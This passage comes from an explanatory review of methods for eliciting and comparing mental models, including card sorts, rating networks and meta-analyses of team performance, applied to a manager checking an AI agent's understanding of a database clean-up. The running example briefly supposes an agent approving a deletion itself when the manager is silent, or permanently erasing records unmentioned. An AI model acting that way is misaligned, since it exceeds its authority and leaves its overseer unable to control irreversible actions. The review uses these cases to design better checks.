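The scale also suits quantities better than events. It's natural to say that more checking decreases the chance of finishing by Friday, but odd to say that approval "increases" deletion. For a task that consists mainly of steps, an ordered map is easier to fill in and read.

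### Sorting cards into piles

Card sorts can be open or closed. In an open sort, people make as many piles as they like and often name them afterwards. In a closed sort, the researcher sets the piles in advance, such as "the agent may do this alone" and "the manager decides", and people only choose where each card goes.

An open sort can show what someone pays attention to. Smith-Jentsch, Ricci and colleagues describe studies by Chi and others in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, such as pulleys or inclined planes, while experts grouped the same problems by the principle that solves them, such as one of Newton's laws. Both groups sorted meaningfully, so they differed in how they organised the problems, not in how carefully they worked.

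To compare two sorts, the researcher turns each into a matrix with a row and a column for every card. A cell contains 1 if the two cards are in the same pile and 0 if they aren't. Adding the matrices of several people gives the number of people who put each pair together. The matrices don't record the names of the piles or the order of the cards within them.

In the database example, the manager's piles are {D, A}, {B, O} and {F}, and the agent's are {D}, {B, O} and {A, F}. The five cards make ten pairs.

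| | Agent: same pile | Agent: different piles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager: same pile | 1 pair (BO) | 1 pair (DA) |
| Manager: different piles | 1 pair (AF) | 7 pairs |

The Rand index is the proportion of pairs that both people sort the same way, whether together or apart. Here it is (1 + 7)/10 = 0.80. The Jaccard index leaves out the pairs that both people keep apart. It divides the number of pairs that both put together by the number that at least one put together, which gives 1/3 = 0.33.

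The Rand index is high mainly because it counts as agreements the seven pairs that neither of them put together. When piles are small, any sort separates most pairs, so two people agree on most pairs even if they group the cards very differently. For example, if two people each sort 20 cards into ten piles of two and have no piles in common, they still agree on 170 of the 190 pairs, and their Rand index is 0.89.

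The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by asking how much agreement we would expect from chance if the piles kept their sizes but the cards were dealt into them at random. The manager and the agent each put two of the ten pairs together, so by chance they would share 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 pairs on average. They actually share 1, and the most they could share is 2:

adjusted Rand = (1 − 0.4) / (2 − 0.4) = 0.375

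A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means identical piles. The two people with no pile in common get −0.06, which describes their sorts much better than 0.89.

With so few cards, even 0.375 is not strong evidence of agreement. There are 15 ways to sort five cards into two pairs and a single card, and five of them share at least one pair with the manager's sort. So an agent that knew nothing about the job would do at least this well a third of the time.

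The individual cells are again more useful. The manager put approval with deletion, and the agent put it with the deadline. But if the agent had put approval with deletion because it saw approval as sign-off on a finished deletion, its piles could have matched the manager's exactly. Like a relatedness rating, a card sort doesn't record the direction of a relationship. Asking the agent to name its piles would help, since names like "things that need permission" and "closing the job" would reveal the difference. Unlike ratings, a card sort also allows each card in only one pile, so a manager who connects approval with both deletion and the order histories has to choose between them.

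### Card sorts in the navy

*Measuring teamwork mental models to support training needs assessment, development, and evaluation* (Smith-Jentsch, Campbell and colleagues, 2001) used a card sort to compare navy personnel's mental models of teamwork with an expert model derived from data on expert team performance. In the first study, higher-ranking personnel had mental models closer to the expert model than lower-ranking personnel did. Higher-ranking personnel also agreed more with one another, as did trainees with more experience.

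An earlier navy study by Smith-Jentsch, Ricci and colleagues used similar teamwork concepts and gives an idea of what such an expert model looks like. The expert divided teamwork into leadership, supporting behaviours, communication, and information exchange. The expert put brevity, clarity, correct phraseology and complete reports under communication, and passing on information and giving situation updates under information exchange, though a novice could easily put all six in one pile.

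The second study in the 2001 paper by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues tested a computer-based training programme meant to bring trainees' models closer to the expert one. Trainees' sorts improved on all three measures, becoming more similar to the expert model, more similar to one another's, and more consistent. The improvement in consistency came after only one hour of training.

The two studies show that a card sort can detect differences in experience and the effects of teaching, as any useful measure must. But rank and experience are only stand-ins for skill, and if an hour of teaching can change a sort, it may be easy to teach people to produce the right one. Someone who has just learned four headings can put the cards under them without working any better in a team. An agent that has just read the manager's project notes could do the same with the headings in the notes.

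The earlier study shows how much can depend on the analysis. Seventeen shipboard instructors ordered 33 cards, following each card with the one they considered most closely related to it. They did this four times, at least 15 minutes apart, both before and after an eight-hour workshop, although some ran out of time. The researchers then analysed the orderings in two ways and compared the results with the model of the person who had developed and taught the course.

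One analysis turned the orderings into Pathfinder networks. The instructors' average closeness to the expert rose from 0.10 to 0.13, a statistically significant increase that still left them far from the expert. The other analysis looked for groups of concepts that stayed together in every ordering and found no significant change, which the researchers suggest may be due to the missing trials or the small number of instructors. They also found the groups easier to interpret than single links, because several neighbouring concepts narrow down what the person could have meant.

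### Order and responsibility in the operating room

The most detailed results come from surgery. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016) studied 20 complete operating teams from two hospitals in Auckland. Each team had two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician. Before each of two simulated emergency abdominal operations, each member read a description of the case and then worked alone on a computer with 20 cards, each naming a task such as "insert urinary catheter" or "close incision".

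The researchers' tool, which they call a card sort, combines an ordered map with a closed sort. Members arranged the cards in the order the tasks should happen, and could put cards side by side if the tasks should happen at the same time. They also chose which of the three professional groups was primarily responsible for making sure each task got done, and could discard cards for tasks they thought unnecessary.

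To score agreement about order, the researchers took the difference between the positions that two people gave each task, divided it by 19 (the largest possible difference) and subtracted the result from 1. For responsibility, two people scored 1 if they named the same group for a task and 0 if they didn't. Averaged over all pairs of team members, agreement was 87% for order and 70% for responsibility. On half of the tasks, agreement about responsibility averaged only 51%.

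Two people who put the 20 cards in random order would score about 65% for order on average, because a card's two positions are rarely at opposite ends. Choosing at random among three groups would give 33% for responsibility. Measured from chance to perfect agreement, the scores are roughly 63% of the way for order and 55% for responsibility. The 87% for order is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the gap between order and responsibility is smaller than in the raw figures.

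The results for single tasks are more worrying than the averages. Everybody agreed that the surgeons make the incision, but agreement on who was responsible for checking the patient's position on the table was 38% and 39% in the two operations, barely better than guessing. Each professional group most often named itself as responsible. Agreement on the order of tasks was lowest, at 57%, for informing the intensive care unit about a patient with a stab wound. Most surgeons thought this should happen at the start, while most nurses and anaesthetic staff put it in the second half of the operation.

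Some of the disagreement about responsibility may come from the method. Members could name only one group, so two people who both thought a task was a joint responsibility might have given different answers. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't test whether the members' answers were correct or whether teams with higher scores performed better. Researchers have also used a card sort in intensive care. They built a model of emergency procedures from interviews, based the card sort on it, and calculated a similarity index for each pair of participants.

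Scoring each task separately works well for the database. The operating-room formula, with 4 as the largest possible difference, gives the agent 1 on the backup and the order histories, 0.75 on deletion and the deadline, and 0.5 on approval. The average of 0.80 would hide the problem, but the lowest score shows that it is with approval.

The question about responsibility would show who is expected to do each step, which an ordered map leaves out. An agent might put approval before deletion and still believe that it may approve the list itself if the manager doesn't reply. A card that reads "decide that the deletion can start" would reveal this disagreement, because the manager and the agent would each assign the card to themselves.

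A sort like this would also take less of the principal's time than ratings. The surgical staff averaged 11 minutes for one operation and 13 for the other. Twenty concepts make 190 pairs, which would take about half an hour to rate at the pace of Johnson and Goldsmith's students.

### Who should supply the concepts?

All the scores in this section depend on both people working with the same concepts. Cooke and colleagues note that agreement is relatively easy to measure when everyone answers every question from a fixed set of responses. But the fixed set also limits what a researcher can find. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues watched ten operations, then had clinicians choose important tasks that are routine in every operation of this kind. This was a sensible way to get comparable cards, but they were unlikely to reveal a misunderstanding about something unusual.

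Supplied concepts can hide a difference completely. Suppose the agent intends to erase the deleted records permanently to free up storage. It could still put the five original cards in the manager's order, B, O, A, D, F, and share all four links. The manager would see a perfect score because no card covered permanent erasure. If the agent had listed its own steps, the manager would probably have noticed the extra one.

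Supplied cards can also suggest the answer, as questions can, and more precise wording makes this worse. A card that reads "get the manager's approval of the list before deleting" removes the ambiguity but gives away the correct order. One way to avoid this is to supply two plausible cards, "manager approves the list of records" and "manager signs off on the finished work", so that neither gives away the answer. The agent can then discard either, as the surgical staff could.

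Concepts that the agent produces itself avoid these problems but are harder to compare. Cooke and colleagues explain that researchers can sort free answers into categories and count how often each occurs, and that they can learn more by also counting which category follows which. In the database example, the manager writes "approval" and the agent writes "sign-off". A researcher could reasonably put both in one category, and the counts would then hide the misunderstanding. The sequence would still show it, because the manager puts this category before deletion and the agent puts it after.

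An omission from a free list is also hard to interpret. An agent that doesn't mention the backup may have forgotten it, or may think it too obvious to mention. Only a direct question can settle this, but asking it reveals to the agent that backups matter.

It therefore makes sense to use both the agent's own concepts and the manager's, starting with the agent's. The agent would write out its steps before it sees any cards, and then put the manager's cards in order. If approval is missing from the agent's list but in the right place among the cards, the manager learns that the agent knows where approval belongs once somebody mentions it, which isn't enough if nobody will mention it during the work. Another reason to show the cards last is that making a map may change the understanding it is supposed to record. Santos and colleagues studied concept mapping as an intervention to help teams develop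 a shared understanding and adapt. The list the agent wrote before seeing the cards is therefore better evidence of what it would have done without them.

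## Do the methods agree with each other, and do they predict team performance?

The manager could ask the agent to rate pairs of concepts, put cards in order, or both. The choice wouldn't matter if the methods had convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same thing give similar results. A useful score also needs predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts how the work will go. Psychologists studying human teams have found that the methods mostly disagree with each other, but many of them modestly predict performance.

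### Three scores for the same pair

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* tests convergent validity most directly. In the study, 96 pairs of students made an ordered map, paired ratings and a causal map of the same eight concepts before flying a combat mission together. Each pair had three scores for how closely the partners agreed, one from each method. If all three scores measured the same shared mental model, a pair that scored high on one should usually have scored high on the others.

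Paired ratings and causal maps had the strongest correlation, at −0.26, which is weak for two measures that researchers often treat as interchangeable. (A negative correlation is expected because the causal map score falls as agreement rises.) The ordered maps were not significantly related to either.

The researchers then matched each student with everyone except their real partner, which made 18,240 pairs. People who have never played together can still see the game similarly, and good measures should agree on whether they do. The correlations were even weaker, at −0.16 between paired ratings and causal maps and 0.05 between paired ratings and ordered maps. Both were statistically significant, but this means little because each student appeared in 190 of the pairs.

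Paired ratings and causal maps also use different formulas, so the researchers tested whether the formulas explained the disagreement. They scored the paired ratings with the formula for causal maps, and the causal maps with a correlation. Scores from the same answers agreed much better than scores from the two methods' separate answers, even when both methods used the same formula. What the researchers asked the students therefore affected agreement more than the choice of formula did.

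*Mental Model Assessments* (Evans, Jentsch and Hitt, 2001) included a card sort in its comparison, with 36 people rating, mapping and sorting the same twenty terms about driving. Different people's results from the same method were more alike than one person's results from the three methods. The order of the tasks also affected the results, which supports the earlier concern that measuring someone's understanding can change it.

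### Ten decisions in SimCity

Resick and colleagues had 56 teams of four students govern a city in the computer game SimCity. One member of each team managed the budget, and the others were responsible for planning, public works and social welfare. Everyone judged the same ten decisions, such as decreasing taxes and building power plants, in three ways:

- They rated how closely each pair of decisions was related, and the researchers turned these ratings into Pathfinder networks.
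- They ranked the ten decisions by priority.
- They rated the importance of each decision separately, from 1 to 5.

Three of the researchers, who knew the game well, agreed on a set of expert answers, so each measure gave a team one score for similarity and another for accuracy. These are the correlations between the measures.

| Measures compared | Similarity scores | Accuracy scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
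| Networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.42 and the 0.37 are statistically significant. The networks and the rankings agreed moderately on which teams had members with similar views, but not at all on which teams were right.

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* suggests that different methods record different kinds of knowledge. Ordered maps record what comes next, paired ratings what is related, and causal maps what affects what. Somebody could know one of these and not another. The paper summarises a study by Banks and Millward (2007), which found no significant relationship between how similar two people's paired ratings were and how many of the same procedures they reported.

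This explanation fits the bottom row of the table less well. Ranking ten decisions by priority and rating the importance of each are very similar tasks, yet the similarity scores from the two correlated at only 0.02. Random error in the scores is probably part of the reason. A student who thinks four decisions are equally important has to rank them anyway, and two students who do this arbitrarily will seem to disagree.

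Part of a score may also come from the way people respond to a particular method. Among Lim and Klein's combat teams, similarity about taskwork correlated 0.55 with similarity about teamwork. That is higher than the correlation between any two of the SimCity measures, even though those all covered the same ten decisions. Soldiers who live and train together may come to see most things alike. The correlation may also come from careless rating, since a team with several careless raters would score low on both topics.

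So a good score on one method gives the manager little evidence of how the agent would do on another. A general score for "shared understanding" can't replace a direct question about the order of approval and deletion.

### Twenty-three studies of agreement and performance

Two methods that measure different things could still each predict how well a team works. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus examined this in a meta-analysis, which combines many studies and gives more weight to those with more teams. They found 23 studies, covering 1,511 teams, that related the similarity of members' mental models to team process or performance. They left out studies of accuracy.

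The table gives their correlations, with the number of studies and teams in brackets. They corrected the correlations for unreliability, which means they estimated what each would be if the measures had no random error. Some studies used more than one method and count in more than one row.

| Method | Team process | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity ratings | 0.27 (6 studies, 271 teams) | 0.23 (9 studies, 483 teams) |
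| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3 studies, 208 teams) | 0.31 (6 studies, 411 teams) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 studies, 302 teams) | 0.39 (6 studies, 566 teams) |
| Analysis of members' own words | too few studies | 0.56 (2 studies, 47 teams) |
| All methods | 0.22 (17 studies, 1,238 teams) | 0.33 (19 studies, 1,363 teams) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus distinguished the content of knowledge from its structure, which is how concepts are related. Methods that record structure predicted team process, but questionnaires, which don't record it, did not. Recording structure made almost no difference to predicting performance. Studies that used Pathfinder, which records structure, had an average correlation with performance of 0.31, and studies that represented no structure had an average of 0.32.

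The distinction is plausible but rests on few studies. The −0.05 for questionnaires is an average of five studies, whose results varied so widely that the researchers estimated a likely range from −0.52 to 0.43. The difference between 0.27 for similarity ratings and 0.17 for maps and sorts could easily be chance. Before correction these figures were 0.24 and 0.16, and with so few teams a rough 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.35 for the ratings and from 0.03 to 0.29 for the maps and sorts. Just seven unpublished studies with no effect would bring the 0.17 down to 0.05. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against detailed comparisons between methods until there are more studies.

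They also put concept maps and card sorts in one category, so their analysis has no separate figure for either.

The 0.39 for questionnaires may not justify replacing the ratings and maps with questions to the agent, because much depends on the questions. Some questionnaires measure how far team members think they agree. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) distinguish this perceived agreement from the agreement that ratings and maps measure. They recommend measuring perceived agreement as well, partly because it is quick, but warn that people can be wrong about how far they agree, as the manager and the agent would have been about approval.

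### What larger reviews added

Later meta-analyses included more studies but did not compare elicitation methods. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, collected 128 studies. They combined similarity and accuracy and found a corrected correlation of 0.39 with performance and 0.32 with team process. They estimated that the true correlation with performance ranges from 0.19 to 0.60 across settings.

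They also looked at transactive memory systems, in which team members know different things and know who knows what. These correlated 0.44 with process and 0.29 with performance. In an earlier review of 65 studies, transactive memory had predicted performance better than shared models had, at 0.44 against 0.32. The order reversed when the number of studies roughly doubled, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the differences between rows in the smaller analysis of 23 studies.

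Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also tested whether team cognition (shared and complementary knowledge together) adds anything to more familiar predictors of performance. Team cohesion and team process together explained 12% of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition made a small but real contribution, raising this to 17%.

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, asked which teams benefit most from team cognition. They found an overall correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, based on 107 studies and 7,778 teams. The 2017 review's analysis of performance also included 107 studies and almost exactly the same number of teams, so the 2021 result doesn't independently confirm the 2017 one.

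Their comparisons between kinds of team are more useful here, because the manager has clear authority over the agent and the two work at different times. In teams with a clear formal leader the correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.35 in teams that largely managed themselves. In teams whose members worked mostly at different times it was 0.22, compared with 0.36 in teams that worked at the same time. Niler and colleagues had expected the opposite for timing, since people who can't talk as they work should depend more on the understanding they already share.

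Only six studies covered teams that worked at different times, so the 0.22 is uncertain. It also comes from groups of people, who differ from an agent in many ways. Still, the evidence is weakest for the human teams whose working arrangements are closest to the manager's.

### After the earthquake

Resick and colleagues also tested which of their measures predicted how well teams governed the city. After three rounds of play, the students watched a simulated newscast about an earthquake and took over a damaged version of the city. The researchers timed how long each team took to build power plants, clear damaged land and build hospitals, the three decisions that prevented a steep loss of population. They called a team's average time its adaptation, and measured results by the city's final population.

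Only the Pathfinder networks, not the priority rankings or importance ratings, predicted speed of adaptation or final population. Teams whose networks were closer to the experts' adapted faster and ended with more residents. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, were 0.28 for speed and 0.34 for population. Similarity between the members' networks had no significant effect of its own on either outcome.

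The timing of the measurement weakens the result for adaptation. The students filled in the measures after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, and by then many teams had probably made the three decisions. A team that had built the power plants quickly would have seen them work, which could have made its ratings more accurate. The population result is a better test of prediction because the researchers counted the residents one round later.

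The failure of the priority rankings is also less conclusive than it looks. Because of missing data, the researchers had rankings from only 42 teams, compared with 56 for the networks and 54 for the importance ratings. If the true correlation were 0.3, about the average in this field, a study of 42 teams would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant result, although the researchers considered that number more than enough.

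Resick and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that all the students wanted to make the city a good place to live. Differences in their rankings may therefore have reflected different ideas of how to do that. The researchers expect rankings to matter more in a negotiation, where members want different things. An agent might not share its manager's priorities, so the SimCity result is a poor reason to leave rankings out of a test.

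The results also conflict with the meta-analysis of 23 studies, in which questionnaires predicted performance at least as well as networks did, and one experiment with one game isn't enough to resolve the conflict.

### Accuracy in the combat teams

Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' mental models three weeks before measuring performance, so their study is stronger evidence that the models predict it. The 71 teams spent a day on six tasks in the jungle, including securing a road junction, laying an ambush and carrying the injured to a helicopter. Trained assessors rated how efficiently and how well each team did every task.

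| | Correlation with performance: similarity | Correlation with performance: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskwork | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

All four correlations are statistically significant. Teams from different battalions had different trainers and assessors, and these differences explained 29% of the variation in performance. After allowing for this, the similarity and accuracy scores for taskwork together explained another 19%, and those for teamwork explained another 10%.

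Accuracy mattered more than similarity in SimCity, but the 0.42 isn't enough to show the same here. When Lim and Klein controlled for battalion, the coefficient was 0.32 for similarity about taskwork and 0.19 for accuracy. Similarity and accuracy are hard to separate because they correlated 0.57. Soldiers who all agree with the captains must also agree with each other.

Other studies also disagree about whether accuracy predicts performance. Lim and Klein report that Marks and colleagues found a relationship in a tank simulation, but that Webber and colleagues (2000) found none. Lim and Klein also report that in a later flight simulator study by Mathieu and others, the quality of members' models had no significant effect of its own.

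It is also unclear whether a team needs both similarity and accuracy. The teamwork results in that flight simulator study suggested that it does. In SimCity, accuracy was strongly related to faster adaptation in teams with low similarity but hardly at all in teams with high similarity, which the researchers took to suggest that a team needs one or the other. Lim and Klein found no interaction in either direction, though they say that 71 teams may have been too few to detect one.

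This dispute matters to the manager only for questions of fact, because a model of the goals and priorities is accurate to the extent that it matches the manager's.

### When members should know different things

Any difference between two people lowers their similarity score, even in teams like the fighter crew, whose members need different knowledge. In SimCity, each student had separate training for a role. Resick and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives every member's model equal weight, and suggest that the model of whoever holds the critical information may matter more after an event like the earthquake.

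Cooke and colleagues developed scores for teams of this kind. In their experiments, a pilot, a camera operator and a route planner flew a simulated drone together. The researchers prepared a separate set of correct answers for each role, so they could score how well each member understood their own role and, separately, the other two.

Suppose the manager and the agent answer twenty questions about the database clean-up. Eight are about the deletion tool, which is the agent's responsibility, six are about the customers, whom the manager knows best, and six are about things both need to know, such as when the agent must wait for approval. If each answers the common questions and those for their own role correctly but gets the other's wrong, they agree on only six of the twenty, a similarity of 0.30. This low score would give the manager no reason to worry, because each answered every question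 about their own role correctly and they agree on everything they both need to know.

Someone still has to assign each question to a role, and this assignment can hide a misunderstanding. If the manager had treated "what approval means" as a question for the manager role alone, the agent's wrong answer wouldn't have counted against it. The common questions should therefore always include any relation the manager has marked as critical, even if only the manager makes the decision it concerns.

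### Does a team's understanding lie in its members' heads?

Cooke and colleagues later objected more fundamentally to measuring shared mental models. They argue that team cognition consists of the members' interaction as they work, a view called interactive team cognition. On this view, researchers should study how members exchange information and respond to events, because comparing what each member has in their head misses most of team cognition, however good the score is.

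The objection has some force, because two people with different ideas of a task can still do it well if one of them notices the difference and speaks up, and two people who share the same idea can fail if neither passes on crucial information. In the flight simulators, similar models helped largely by improving coordination and communication, which also suggests that much of a team's performance depends on how its members interact.

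But a test that each soldier took alone predicted how the team would perform in the jungle three weeks later, which we would not expect if mental models were irrelevant. Across many studies, the correlation between mental models and team performance averages about 0.3. Individual answers therefore help predict how a team will perform, though this does not show that matching models caused the good performance, since able and motivated people might both learn the task better and do it better.

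*Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill* (Munoz Galvez, 2014) found that mental models were about as strongly related to performance in teams as in people working alone. In the study, 243 people did a computer simulation of search and rescue around oil rigs, both alone and in 81 teams of three. A person working alone did all the jobs, while each team member had one. Munoz Galvez had expected interaction between members to weaken the relationship in teams.

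This study is some evidence against the view that working together makes individual mental models unimportant. It is also the study closest to the agent's situation, because it includes people who did the whole job alone. Their mental models predicted performance even though they had no teammate to coordinate with, so a good model must help in some way besides coordination.

The predictive findings leave most of the differences between teams unexplained, since a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation in performance. Interaction could account for a good part of the rest. Measuring both knowledge and interaction could therefore be useful, but at different times. Researchers can observe interaction only once the work has begun, whereas the manager wants to find the misunderstanding about approval beforehand. The objection does show that a test of the agent's knowledge would miss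 whether the agent asks when it is unsure. An agent that had the wrong idea of approval but checked with the manager before deleting anything would do no harm.

### What a correlation says about one pair

Correlations of this size are much better suited to decisions about groups than to the manager's decision about one agent. The relevant correlation for an actual score is the one before correction for random error, because the manager's test will contain such error too. It was 0.29 across all methods in the meta-analysis of 23 studies.

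If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.29, a team that is above average in similarity would have about a 59% chance of being above average in performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Even a team that scores higher on similarity than 90% of the others would have about a one in three chance of performing below average.

The same correlation can be useful across a large number of teams. An organisation that briefs hundreds of teams could compare two briefings and choose the one that leads to more similar mental models. If similarity causes better performance, the teams should do better on average, even though the score is wrong about many individual teams.

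Another problem is that the scores were low and covered a narrow range. The average similarity in Lim and Klein's teams was 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, so two soldiers typically shared a fifth of the links in their networks. Most teams were within a few hundredths of this average. In SimCity the average closeness of members' networks was 0.27. These studies can show that teams with slightly more agreement tend to do slightly better. But the manager would want the agent to agree on nearly everything important, and no team in these studies agreed that much.

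The studies also measured performance on a scale, such as how many residents a city had or how efficiently soldiers secured a bridge. The manager is worried about one serious mistake, the agent deleting records without approval. To rely on a score, the manager would need to know how often agents with that score make this mistake, which can't be worked out from a correlation with overall performance.

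## Have these methods been tried with AI systems?

The correlations between mental models and performance all come from teams of people. Researchers have also used these methods to study people working with an AI, but most studies measured only the people. In a few experiments, the designers wrote the AI's "mental model" themselves, so they didn't need to elicit it. More recently, researchers have had language models sort cards in place of human participants, which is closer to what the manager wants to do with the agent.

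### Gaps in the measurement of human-AI teams

According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, researchers in 2022 still lacked consistent terms for shared mental models in these teams and effective ways to measure them. The review adds that many experiments on shared mental models don't measure them at all. One experiment it describes treated a shared display as a shared task model, and reading a teammate's job description as a shared team model. A manager makes the same mistake by assuming that an agent understands the job because it has read the instruction.

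Other researchers relied on people's impressions. In a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards, described in the review, people worked with virtual agents and rated the quality of their shared mental model. Those who rated it higher also trusted the agent more. These ratings measured perceived agreement, and the manager in the database example would have reported good agreement about approval.

The review also found that most authors prefer to compare the expectations that mental models produce rather than the underlying representations, because matching expectations are what should help a team. This suits an AI quite well, because the manager can ask the agent what it will do if nobody has replied by Thursday and compare the answer with what the manager would want, without interpreting the model's internal states.

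Researchers had mainly used elicitation to test the theory that shared mental models improve performance. According to the review, they weren't yet using it to help team members bring their models closer together. The manager needs it for the second purpose, because finding a misunderstanding about approval only helps if somebody then corrects it.

### Teammates who only seemed to be AI

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2023) used the standard method from team research in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*. According to *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023), 75 students formed 30 teams, which had to escape from an island in a computer simulation without talking or writing to each other. Fifteen teams had three students each. In the other fifteen, two students played with what they believed was an AI, but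 a person working for the researchers controlled it.

The students compared features of the task and the team in pairs, and marked each pair as positively related, negatively related or unrelated. The researchers turned the answers into Pathfinder networks and scored how similar they were. Shi gives these averages:

| | Three students | Two students and a supposed AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team model | 0.31 | 0.26 |
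| Task model | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The supposed AI made almost no difference to how similarly the students understood the task. Students in teams with a supposed AI may have had less similar ideas of the team, but the evidence is weak. With 15 teams in each group and standard deviations of 0.09, a gap of at least 0.05 would arise by chance about 14% of the time. It's also unclear how the scores related to performance, because Shi describes the teams with a supposed AI as worse overall in one place and slightly better in another.

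These scores compare the students with one another, and there was no AI to question. In the database example, the equivalent would be testing whether the manager and a colleague have the same idea of the agent. They might agree completely and both be wrong about what the agent will do.

A related study, *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, also used only human players. The researchers told some of the 46 teams that one or more members were autonomous agents, then interviewed the players instead of scoring their similarity. According to Shi's summary of the interviews, players who thought they had two artificial teammates focused on their own tasks and communicated little. This finding is about people's expectations of an AI, which may have changed a good deal since people began using AI agents at work.

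*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024) studied twenty teams of three or four people who worked on a difficult puzzle with a voice assistant as an artificial teammate. The assistant gave some teams helpful information and others misleading information. What it said affected what the teams discussed, the words they used and how closely their mental models aligned. The teams even adopted its terms for things peripheral to the puzzle.

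Here too the researchers studied the alignment of the people's models, but the result also matters when comparing a person with an AI. A manager who reads the agent's plan first may start to call approval "sign-off" and sort the cards accordingly. The similarity score would then rise because the manager's thinking had shifted towards the agent's. The manager should therefore sort the cards before seeing anything the agent has written.

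### Mental models that the designers wrote

Two experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied what happens when a person and an AI understand a task differently. In the main experiment of *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023), 117 people decided where on a map to place relief supplies before a storm. The map was a grid of 100 squares, and an AI marked the nine-square area it had calculated to be best. Walsh notes that this AI was a simple maximising algorithm that most people wouldn't call intelligent.

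Walsh built two possible misunderstandings into the task. Purple squares were evacuated areas and took away 25 points, but some participants read in their instructions that these squares were densely populated and worth 50 points. Red squares were valuable but too dangerous to use, and the software blocked people from choosing them. One version of the AI took this into account, while the other rated a blocked square highest in half of the 12 rounds. Walsh tested participants after the briefing to check that they had absorbed the version of the facts they were given.

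People with the wrong value for purple squares scored about 13 points lower, out of 100, than people with correct information. The gap was about 22 points if they also wrongly believed that the AI had the same information as they did. People who worked with an AI that knew about the red squares looked up less information and scored about 5 points higher, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Walsh concludes that a shared mental model improves accuracy and speed, and that a model of the teammate has mixed effects when only the person or only the AI has one.

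This is better evidence of cause than the correlations from human teams, because Walsh assigned the mental models. But the design partly guarantees the size of the effect, since anyone who thinks a square is worth 50 points when it deducts 25 will choose it and lose points.

Some people had the wrong value for purple squares and knew that the AI valued them differently, but didn't know which side was right. At first they did as badly as the people who thought the AI agreed with them, but over the 12 rounds they made up much of the difference. So it may help the manager to learn that the agent has a different idea of approval, even before anyone knows why. The participants saw their score after every round, though, and could use it to work out who was right. The manager wouldn't get this kind of feedback until the agent had deleted some records.

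Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, put 80 people each in charge of two AI agents in a similar task. One agent suggested where to send food and the other where to send a generator. Each agent also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a map for the person. The two agents' maps matched for half of the participants and conflicted for the other half. Narayanan and Feigh call the agents' mental models compatible or incompatible, but they scripted the maps themselves. They explained to half of the people in each condition how the agents processed the information and what errors to expect.

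When the maps conflicted, people who had received no explanation made better decisions on average, but they took longer and looked at more information. People who had the explanation accepted more of the agents' suggestions and found the work less demanding. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation created an "illusion of understanding" at first, while people without it stayed vigilant because they could see that something was inconsistent.

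They also argue that the explanation helps over time, because people who had it improved significantly over the 12 rounds and the others did not. The evidence for this is weak. Scores rose by 1.03 per round with the explanation and 0.57 without it, each with a margin of 0.4. If those margins are standard errors, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The result suggests that the manager might check the agent's work less carefully after it has passed a test. The comparison is loose, because Narayanan and Feigh gave people an explanation, not a test result. But if false reassurance led the manager not to look at the list of records, the test would do more harm than having no test.

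In both experiments, the researchers knew what the AI's model contained because they had programmed it. This let them study the effects of a mismatch, but they didn't have to solve the manager's problem of finding out what the agent's model is.

### What an AI can infer about a person

Walsh also tried the reverse, which was to build an AI's model of its user. In an earlier version of the storm task, people could open six maps showing things such as population, power cuts and flooding. Walsh recorded which maps each person opened and for how long, then used a regression to estimate which maps the person's choices depended on. A program trained on these estimates could identify a person's strategy from clicks and viewing times alone, with 87% accuracy for a map of Chicago and 82% for one of Houston.

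Those percentages measure how well the program reproduced the regression's labels. Walsh didn't ask people whether the labels were right, so the program could match them and still misdescribe how someone decided. Walsh also warns that some strategies came from very few participants, which makes it hard to train a program to recognise them in new people.

In a later experiment, Walsh sorted 90 people into groups by their inferred strategies and gave some of them one of two decision aids. One suited people who rely on a few pieces of information, and the other suited people who weigh many. Both aids improved decisions, but matching the aid to the person's strategy made no difference, so inferring the strategy was of little use, at least in this task.

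An agent could learn something about the manager in the same way. If the manager always opens the order histories before approving a deletion, the agent can infer that the histories matter. But clicks, like similarity ratings, don't show whether the manager would miss the Friday deadline to finish checking them.

In another of Walsh's experiments, participants who knew which rules an AI was supposed to follow judged how well it had followed them. They were good at this overall, but they tended to treat its performance as simply good or bad and were less accurate about cases in between. They were also noticeably worse at spotting when the AI had broken the rule about no-go areas, although these areas were the easiest feature to see on the map. Walsh suspects that people ignored this rule because it was ranked last in importance.

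This result is awkward for a principal who plans to check an agent's answers by eye, because a rule about what the agent must never do can be overlooked at the bottom of a list of preferences. That is another reason to mark "approval before deletion" as a critical relation and check it separately.

### Agents whose goals someone can read

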